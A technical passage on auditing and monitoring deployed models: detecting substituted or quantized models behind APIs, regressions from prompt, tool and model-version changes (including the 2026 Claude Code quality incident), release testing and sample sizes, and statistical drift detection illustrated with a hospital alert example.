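Customers who don't have the weights can sometimes still get log probabilities from the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and check whether the average log probabilities shift. This method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier audits. But it compares a service only with its own past, so it misses faults that were there from the start.

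### Testing from text alone

For services that return only text, as many do, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. The tester collects, for example, ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service and the same number from a reference copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The distance between the sets is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas for identical models it would be about zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how often chance alone produces a distance of 6 or more.

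The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks, using an average of ten answers per prompt. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. For closed models, the developer's official service can be the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test in this way on three unofficial resellers. Two models that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

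A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ordinary user questions, each asked only once. For each question, the researchers generate a set of answers, typically 100, with a local copy of the model and rank the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

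Both tests struggle when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, calibrated them to tolerate the various temperatures, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions that honest providers use. With 200 requests, of which 10% went to a substitute, neither test detected anything. API-TAIL first adjusts for whatever shifts all the answers together and then counts individual answers that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. For short answers from a service advertised as Qwen3.8-27B, it detected substitution at these rates:

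| Substitute | 5% of requests replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release of the same size | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Smaller model of the same family | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Model from another developer | 76% | 100% | 100% |

This test can also miss faults that affect only a small share of requests. It raised an alarm here only when more than seven of the 200 answers were atypical, and a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would change only one or two. API-TAIL also treats 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations by design, so a customer worried about quantization needs a different test.

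The ties that cause trouble in bf16 can also help detect changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts at which a model's top two tokens are tied, because even a slight change to the model will then alter which one appears. Their method needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. Like tracking log probabilities, it shows that something has changed but not whether the service was right to begin with.

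### Checking tool calls across hosting companies

For an agent, a small formatting error can matter more than a slightly different choice of words, because the program that receives an invalid tool call cannot run it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each company that hosts its Kimi K2 models and compares their responses with those of Moonshot's official service. One measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose structure is valid. Another, trigger similarity, is an F1 score for whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. It combines the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made.

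The repository's latest results date from 15 November 2025. These are some of them for the September 2025 version of K2:

| Provider | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

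Groq's result shows why both measures are necessary. Every call it made was valid, but it often called a tool when the official service did not, or the reverse. Because the model's answers are partly random, even Moonshot's official service averaged only 84% similarity when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%.

Neither measure shows whether a call was useful, because a search for the wrong patient's records can still have a valid structure. Moonshot also competes with the companies it grades, but it has published the program and half of the test requests, so others can repeat much of the test.

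Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that a service enforces the right sampling settings, then tests image input, long answers, tool calls and complete coding tasks. The long answers are meant to expose quantization damage and faults in stored intermediate results that short tests miss. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits a hosting company better than a small customer. In the announcement, Moonshot gives scores only for its own service and promises a public leaderboard of other services.

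The 2025 tables are already of limited use for choosing a provider. Moonshot plans to retire its own K2 services at the end of December 2026, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models by the end of December*. In October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of the newer Kimi K3. A provider's K2 score is weak evidence of how well it runs K3, which may have a different template and number format. An engine update can also change the result for either model.

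## Testing changes to prompts, tools and model versions

A product built on a language model can get worse even when every server runs the model correctly, either because someone changes the harness or because the provider replaces the model while the harness stays the same. A team can check whether the model and harness still work well together by running the old and new combinations on the same tasks and comparing the results, but it may need thousands of tasks to detect a small decline.

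### How a harness and a model stop fitting

Suppose the developers of the hospital's note-drafting agent wrote its prompt by trial and error for one version of a model. Any of these changes could spoil the notes without causing an error message:

- Model version: the old model always listed allergies, so nobody put that in the prompt. The new one follows instructions more literally and leaves them out.
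- Tool definition: the laboratory search used to return the latest result, and now returns the week's average unless the agent asks for something else.
- Conversation state: to save money, the software deletes the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent no longer knows why it ruled out a drug.
- Search index: the agent retrieves last year's treatment guideline because nobody has removed it.
- Default setting: someone lowers the amount of reasoning to make the agent faster.

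The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sydney Lewis with a mid-sized open-weight model on programming tasks. After one change to the harness, the agent fixed an average of 49% of failing software tests, up from 28%. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 produced working code for 83.2% of tasks in the Claude Code harness but only 63.1% in Cursor, mostly because it ran out of time there.

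Losing conversation state can be just as harmful. When Cursor removed earlier reasoning from conversations with GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, the model's performance on Cursor's own benchmark fell by 30%. OpenAI measured a fall of only 3% for GPT-5 on a different benchmark, so the damage depends on the model or the task. Cursor now has an alert for missing reasoning.

### Prompts written for an older model

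*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) describes a model upgrade at Tursio, whose search product turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, passed every test on that model, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4-32k put results in date order for questions about a trend "over time" without being told to, but GPT-4.1 often did not. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4.1 guide that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. After Tursio spelled out its rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

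Tursio's developers had adjusted the prompts until the old model passed every test, so almost any other model would have looked worse at first. The new score also comes from prompts fitted to the tests, so it doesn't show how well the product handles other questions. To measure that, a team needs some tasks that it hasn't used to rewrite the prompts.

Model updates are especially risky for requirements that the prompt does not state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that results got worse in 22.9% of cases after an update. Accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One small GPT-4o update made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because the models met fewer of them on average as the list grew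 longer.

The same model upgrade can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, using two fixed prompts. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% with a short prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% with a prompt that included a detailed rubric.

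With the short prompt, the old model graded correctly and the new model incorrectly in 28.0% of cases across both sets of queries. Yu and colleagues describe this as 28% of the old model's correct grades. The accuracy figures are consistent only if it is 28% of all grades, which means the new model got nearly half of the old model's correct grades wrong. In the smaller change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% went from right to wrong.

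An upgrade that raises a model's average accuracy can still cause it to fail on inputs the old version handled correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five upgrades of small open-weight models. The upgrades raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed between 10 and 17 that the old one had solved. None of the warning signs they tested, such as low confidence, predicted these failures for every task and every pair of models.

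Format errors are easier to detect. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some models added explanations to output that should have contained only code, and one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced server change as the cause, but ordinary randomness in the model's answers could also explain a single failure.

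### Tools that change under an agent

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers, and their owners can change them at any time. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

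To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 123 servers in up to five rounds, imitating real changes. Agents attempted 201 tasks, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

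Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average and rewriting a description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. Even a helpful description can mislead an agent. In one task, a tool for finding train tickets accepted a city name, but its new description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only two stations and missed other trains, so its score fell from 10 to 5.

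The agents in this experiment read each set of tools afresh, and nobody had tuned their prompts to the originals, so the decline shows that the later tools were harder to use. A deployed agent whose prompt refers to the old tools could do even worse. Liu and colleagues also tested 50 real past versions of servers, and the three models scored 4% to 12% lower on these than on the current ones. But these versions predate the tools the tasks were written for, so the result is only indirect evidence about updates.

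Some of the errors caused by tool changes can be fixed without retraining the model. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested this by renaming parameters, leaving outdated examples in descriptions and adding similar-looking tools. Its software compares each tool call with the current definition. If the call is invalid, the software sends the model a description of the specific error and a request to correct it. With a small model on 200 tasks, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% but used 47% more tokens. In a separate run, just asking the model again achieved only 61.0%.

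This repair works only if the call breaks a rule that software can check. All 45 failures that the changes caused on those 200 tasks involved such a call. Liu and colleagues analysed errors in three much stronger models and found that invalid calls hardly increased, while errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. A hospital with a strong model therefore also needs to check whether the agent completed the task.

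### Documents that are out of date

A search index can become outdated even if nobody changes it, because the facts its documents describe can change. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, such as advice on the routine use of beta-blockers after some heart attacks. They gave models a superseded document on questions the models had answered correctly without one.

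The document changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 30% of cases for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. With an instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Developers may tell a model to rely on retrieved documents to stop it from inventing facts, but this instruction can make an outdated index more dangerous.

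Adding the new guideline to the index may not be enough. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a test based on changes in Wikipedia, and found that models did at least 20% worse when the search returned an outdated passage alongside the current one. This happened even though the models had instructions to prefer recent information and every document showed when it was last modified.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that dates alone had little effect. When the text explicitly stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 test cases. Ranking newer documents higher reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. The hospital should therefore remove superseded guidelines or mark them with an end date, and test how the agent handles a few of them.

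### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to report that it had become less capable. By 14 April, the business press had taken up the story, in Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later that month, attributes the decline to three changes in the harness:

| Introduced | Change | Models affected | Ended |
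|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March | Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| 16 April | Length limit in the prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

The model weights had not changed, and developers who connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected.

The first change concerned how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the interface seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and announced this inside the product. Users complained, but most kept medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". In this case, Anthropic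 had seen the decline in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

On 26 March, engineers tried to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. After an hour without activity, the servers no longer hold a processed copy of the conversation and have to process it again. The engineers meant to delete old reasoning once at that point, but a programming error made the software delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the repeated deletions also caused extra processing, which used up customers' allowances faster.

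This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated experiment on the servers that staff used made the fault harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

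Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), a developer commenting on the incident in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the error, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The April change was meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. A new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

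Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised several remedies:

- More staff will use exactly the version that the public uses.
- Every change to the prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
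- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a soak period and a gradual release.
- The automated code reviewer will see code from related projects.

The announcement does not specify how small a decline the new evaluations should be able to detect.

### What the outside audit got right

Stella Laurenzo published an audit of Claude Code's session logs before Anthropic explained the problem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The text of the audit appears in benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote the analysis from 6,852 session files covering 30 January to 1 April.

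Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the first two weeks, but only 2.0 after 8 March. The audit also estimated that Claude's reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February, and linked the decline in quality to an update that hid the reasoning from users.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team confirmed that the default effort had been lowered and that Opus 4.6 had begun to set the length of its own reasoning on 9 February. He rejected the audit's main explanation because hiding the reasoning affected only the display. Anthropic later confirmed that quality had declined, as users had reported, and that Claude Code had been discarding reasoning since 26 March, but it did not confirm the 67% estimate.

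According to InfoQ, the audit's symptoms closely match the three causes, but the dates match less well. Claude was reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The audit also ended before Anthropic introduced the length limit. The change of 9 February may have contributed, but Anthropic does not list it among the causes. The logs come from only four projects, and the user was running many more sessions in parallel by March, so some of the difference may come from a change in the work.

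### A procedure for releasing a change

A team that wants to change a prompt, a tool or a model can proceed in seven steps:

1. Pin the versions. Fix the model, prompt, tool definitions, settings and search index, so that only one of them changes at a time.
2. Run a fixed set of tasks on the old and new combinations, separately for each model that the product offers.
3. Remove prompt lines one at a time and rerun the tasks, to find lines that do harm or no longer help.
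4. Run the new version in shadow deployment, like the hospital's silent run of its alert.
5. Start a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users.
6. Keep it at that share for a soak period, so that slow or rare faults have time to appear.
7. Follow a stop rule, written in advance, that says which results will end the release and bring back the old version.

For the second step, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of core tasks and past failures, which the team reruns whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises rerunning such tests even after minor model updates. Given the Claude Code incident, it seems sensible to rerun them after changes to default settings or the handling of old conversations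 too. The tasks should also cover unusual conditions, such as a session resumed after two hours.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so comparing its output before and after a change word for word is of little use. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests testing properties that should hold across runs. For example, if two medical charts differ only in the patient's name, the notes the model writes from them should list the same drugs.

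If a team tests a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two harmless lines will appear to matter by chance. The team should therefore retest any suspicious line on new tasks. The method can also miss lines that do harm only together. Anthropic found that its length limit reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Shadow deployment is harder for an agent than for a risk score. The hospital can't let two agents write in the same chart, so the new version's changes have to go to a copy. In a conversation, the user replies to the old version's answers, so the shadow run shows the new version's next reply but not how the conversation would have continued. Only a canary release shows that, and it has to last long enough. For example, a canary release of a change to idle sessions can't reveal anything if it lasts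 less than an hour.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and the team wants to know if a new version completes only 67%. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power), z₂ is 0.84:

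n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

That is about 3,800 tasks per version. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, uses a variant of the formula that looks only for declines, which reduces the number to about 2,960. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes only about 350 tasks per version by the first formula.

Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number, because a task that both complete or both fail adds no noise to the comparison. What matters is how many tasks the new version breaks (b) and how many it repairs (r), as shares of all tasks:

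n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × (b + r) / (b − r)²

| Broken | Repaired | Net fall | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 610 |
| 12% | 9% | 3 points | 1,830 |
| 23% | 20% | 3 points | 3,750 |

In the last row, whether one version succeeds on a task is almost unrelated to whether the other does, so testing both on the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. A small update is probably closer to the first row. Some tasks will be broken or repaired by randomness alone, and running the old version twice shows how many.

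With 200 separate tasks per version, a test can reliably detect only falls of about 13 points or more. If the old version scores 70% and the new one 68%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 7. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the new version is safe.

*AgentAssay* reports a regression only if the fall in performance is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This avoids false alarms over trivial differences, but a small test will miss most regressions. A safer rule for releases is to set the largest acceptable fall and require a confidence interval that rules out anything larger.

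The same arithmetic determines how long a canary release must last. Suppose a product handles 10,000 tasks a day and 5% of them go to the new version. Because the old version's sample is much larger, about 2,000 canary tasks are enough to detect the fall from 70% to 67%. Collecting them takes four days. It takes longer if a few users account for many of the tasks, because one user's tasks tend to succeed or fail together. The team also needs a way to tell whether each live task succeeded.

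Checking the results every day increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall risk to about 19%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks, which gives 0.5% for each of the ten. Some events, such as an agent writing in the wrong patient's chart, should stop the release without a statistical test.

### Keeping an old version or upgrading

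Pinning a model version protects a product from unexpected model changes, but usually not for long. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Tursio had a year's notice before GPT-4-32k shut down. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but has to maintain the serving software itself.

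Also, when one component is pinned, the rest of the system can still change. Users who had chosen Opus 4.6 in Claude Code kept the same model throughout March 2026 but still received the lower default effort and the caching fault. A change to the servers can alter how a pinned model behaves, too.

Staying on an old version can also lead to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found that upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of relevance grades from right to wrong, while going back from 3.1 to 3 did so for 21.8%. A team that keeps an older, cheaper model to avoid new errors may therefore lose more correct answers than it protects.

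A system can in principle use both versions. Sheng and Lu used a warning sign to pick the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong, and sent those back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points on the set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They had also chosen the warning sign after seeing the results.

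For most products, it makes sense to pin the current version and start testing its successor as soon as it appears, without waiting for a retirement notice. Three months is not long for a product like Tursio's, which calls language models an average of 33 times per question. The upgrade, including the soak period, should be complete before the old model shuts down, because the team can't return to it afterwards.

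## Detecting harmful change after launch

After a release passes its canary stage, the conditions around it keep changing. Patients get sicker, doctors adopt new treatments, and other teams edit the tables that feed the model. Methods for detecting these changes differ mainly in the data they need. Some use only the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately. Others need labels, which arrive late and can be distorted by the model's own alerts.

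### Comparing inputs with a reference period

The population stability index (PSI) compares the distribution of one input with its distribution in a reference period, such as the first month after launch. Engineers divide the input's range into bins and calculate:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of new cases. Suppose the invented hospital divides its patients into four age groups of equal size, and the shares later become 10, 20, 30 and 40%:

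| Age group | Reference | New | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Oldest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.23 is worth investigating. The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and only 50 new patients, the index averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. The index also depends on where engineers set the bin boundaries, and it becomes infinite if one of the bins is empty.

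The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It uses F(x), the share of cases with a value of x or less, and finds the largest gap between the two periods:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the example, half of the reference patients fall in the two younger groups but only 30% of the new ones do, so D is at least 0.20. With n cases in one period and m in the other, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm). This threshold is about 0.06 for two samples of 1,000 and 0.006 for two samples of 100,000. So with enough data, the test flags differences too small to matter.

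Both methods examine one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs go together. If a new ward admits young patients with failing kidneys and old patients with healthy ones, the distributions of age and creatinine may each look normal. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It converts each case x into a list of numbers φ(x), which includes combinations of inputs, and measures the distance between the two averages:

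MMD² = ‖mean φ(new) − mean φ(reference)‖²

A shuffling test, like the one for comparing two sets of language-model answers, shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. For a suitable φ, two distributions have the same average value of φ only if they are identical, so with unlimited data the method would detect any change. With only a few hundred cases, though, the choice of φ determines which changes it can detect.

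If the hospital tests 200 independent features every day at the 5% level, it gets ten false alarms a day on average. Dividing the 5% by 200 reduces that to about one every 20 days, but each feature then has to shift further before it sets off an alarm. The tests also don't account for how the model uses its inputs, so a shift in a feature that barely affects the score sets off the same alarm as a shift in the most important one.

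### Watching the outputs

A change in a model's outputs is more likely to matter than a change in its inputs, because each input affects the outputs only as much as the model uses it. The easiest output to watch is the number of alerts. In the invented example, the missing blood test lowered the daily count only from 135 to 120, but the weekly total fell from 945 to 840, a drop of nearly four times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. However, many patients stay for several days, so the daily counts are not independent and the weekly total varies more than this calculation assumes. The hospital should therefore base its limits for normal variation on past weekly totals.

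A model's outputs can stay the same while its accuracy falls. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with certain readings, those readings still produce the same risk scores, which are now too high. Outputs can also change for a good reason, which may be why the number of sepsis alerts changed at the start of the pandemic.

Another option is to compare the model's outputs with those of other models. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a monitor for software that detects brain bleeds on scans. The monitor measures how often the software agrees with five independent models and flags cases with little agreement for radiologists. This works without access to a commercial product's internals. However, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out, agreement can increase under a distribution shift even when the predictions are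 consistently wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is well calibrated, its own probabilities provide an estimate of its accuracy. For n alerts with predicted risks r₁ to rₙ:

estimated PPV = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If the hospital's 135 alerts have an average predicted risk of 30%, about 40 of them should be correct. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the formula is calibrated. After the new treatment halves every patient's risk, the formula still predicts an average of 30%, but the true average is 15%.

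*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that when conditions changed, methods that relied on confidence tended to underestimate the detectors' error rate. Methods that compared the whole distribution of outputs with the training labels did better. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence scores separately for each class, because a single correction works poorly when one class is rare. They report accurate estimates under a range of shifts, mainly those caused by changes in the conditions of data collection. But the correction has to come from older labelled cases, so it can't account for a new treatment.

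*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without an assumption linking the old data to the new, additional unlabelled inputs can't reveal how the labels have changed. For example, two hospitals could have identical inputs but different outcomes, and any method that uses only inputs would give both the same answer. People using such a method therefore need to know what kind of shift has occurred.

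*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from assuming the wrong kind of shift. The model in the experiment predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers used the service less. In another, a faulty join set recorded activity to zero for half of the customers, although they were as active as before. The two changes look similar in the data.

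Leest and colleagues compared two established methods. Importance weighting recalculates accuracy on old, labelled cases, giving each a weight of p_new(x) / p_ref(x), so that types of customer who have become more common count for more. It assumes that customers with the same recorded inputs still behave the same. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and borrows its label, which assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and PPV:

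| What happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, or when both changes happened at once, it did worse than assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults such as failed joins as they occur, reproducing them on old labelled data, and adjusting separately for the change in customers. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, though they had simulated the faults and so knew what to look for.

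### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts in chest X-rays

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift alarms indicate harm. They took two public models that detect five conditions on chest X-rays and altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them to different degrees. One monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of the model's internal representation, the long list of numbers from which its last layer computes the outputs. Another applied MMD to the outputs.

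The representation monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of model and alteration, and the output monitor for 52%. With unaltered images, both raised alarms in only one or two of 30 tests per model.

To find out what the alarms meant, Badea and colleagues changed the internal representation only in directions that the last layer ignores. Every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places, so the change could not harm the model's predictions. The representation monitor nevertheless detected the change and raised an alarm in all six tests, while the output monitor raised none.

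The researchers then checked which signals predicted the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). On types of alteration they had not used to fit the prediction, the shift in average output probability predicted the increase with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average increase. Neither signal from the representation did significantly better than that guess.

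How well each monitor did depended on the definition of harm, however. MMD on the representation predicted losses in AUC best, while the shift in average probability did worse than the simple guess. A hospital that uses the model to rank patients may therefore need a different monitor from one that relies on the predicted probabilities.

The alterations were artificial, and both models had AUCs below the 0.75 minimum that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. They kept the models but narrowed their claims. Two other models, with AUCs of about 0.77, showed the same separation between detectable and harmful change. No patients were involved, so "harm" here means a worse score on a measure of accuracy. The experiment shows only that even a valid drift alarm can be irrelevant to the model's predictions.

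### Reviewing a sample of alerts

With labels, the hospital can measure accuracy directly. The missing blood test, for example, reduces the alert's PPV from 30% to 21%. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁, clinicians have to review about this many randomly chosen alerts:

n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645 because only falls count, and z₂ is again 0.84 for 80% power. With p₀ = 30% and p₁ = 20%:

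n = (1.645 × 0.458 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 120

If the alert is working normally, about 36 of the 120 reviewed alerts will be correct, and the hospital should investigate if 27 or fewer are. If it reviews a tenth of the 135 daily alerts, it will reach 120 in nine days, then must wait for the last outcomes. That wait is a day for deterioration but can be months for other predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome when the wait is long. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could track how well it predicts five-day survival. This gives a useful warning only if predictions of the two outcomes tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

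PPV also leaves out patients who never set off an alert. The hospital can find the ones it missed by checking which patients deteriorated without an alert. With the blood test missing, there are 25 of these patients a day instead of ten, more than five standard deviations above normal. The hospital could therefore detect the fault from a single day's outcomes, provided that its records reliably show who deteriorated.

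The sample of 120 is meant for one decision. If the hospital recalculates the PPV every day and reacts to the first bad result, false alarms become more likely, as they do with repeated checks on a canary release. Control charts are designed for repeated looking. One type, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), keeps a running score S that starts at zero and changes after each reviewed alert:

S_new = max(0, S_old + w)

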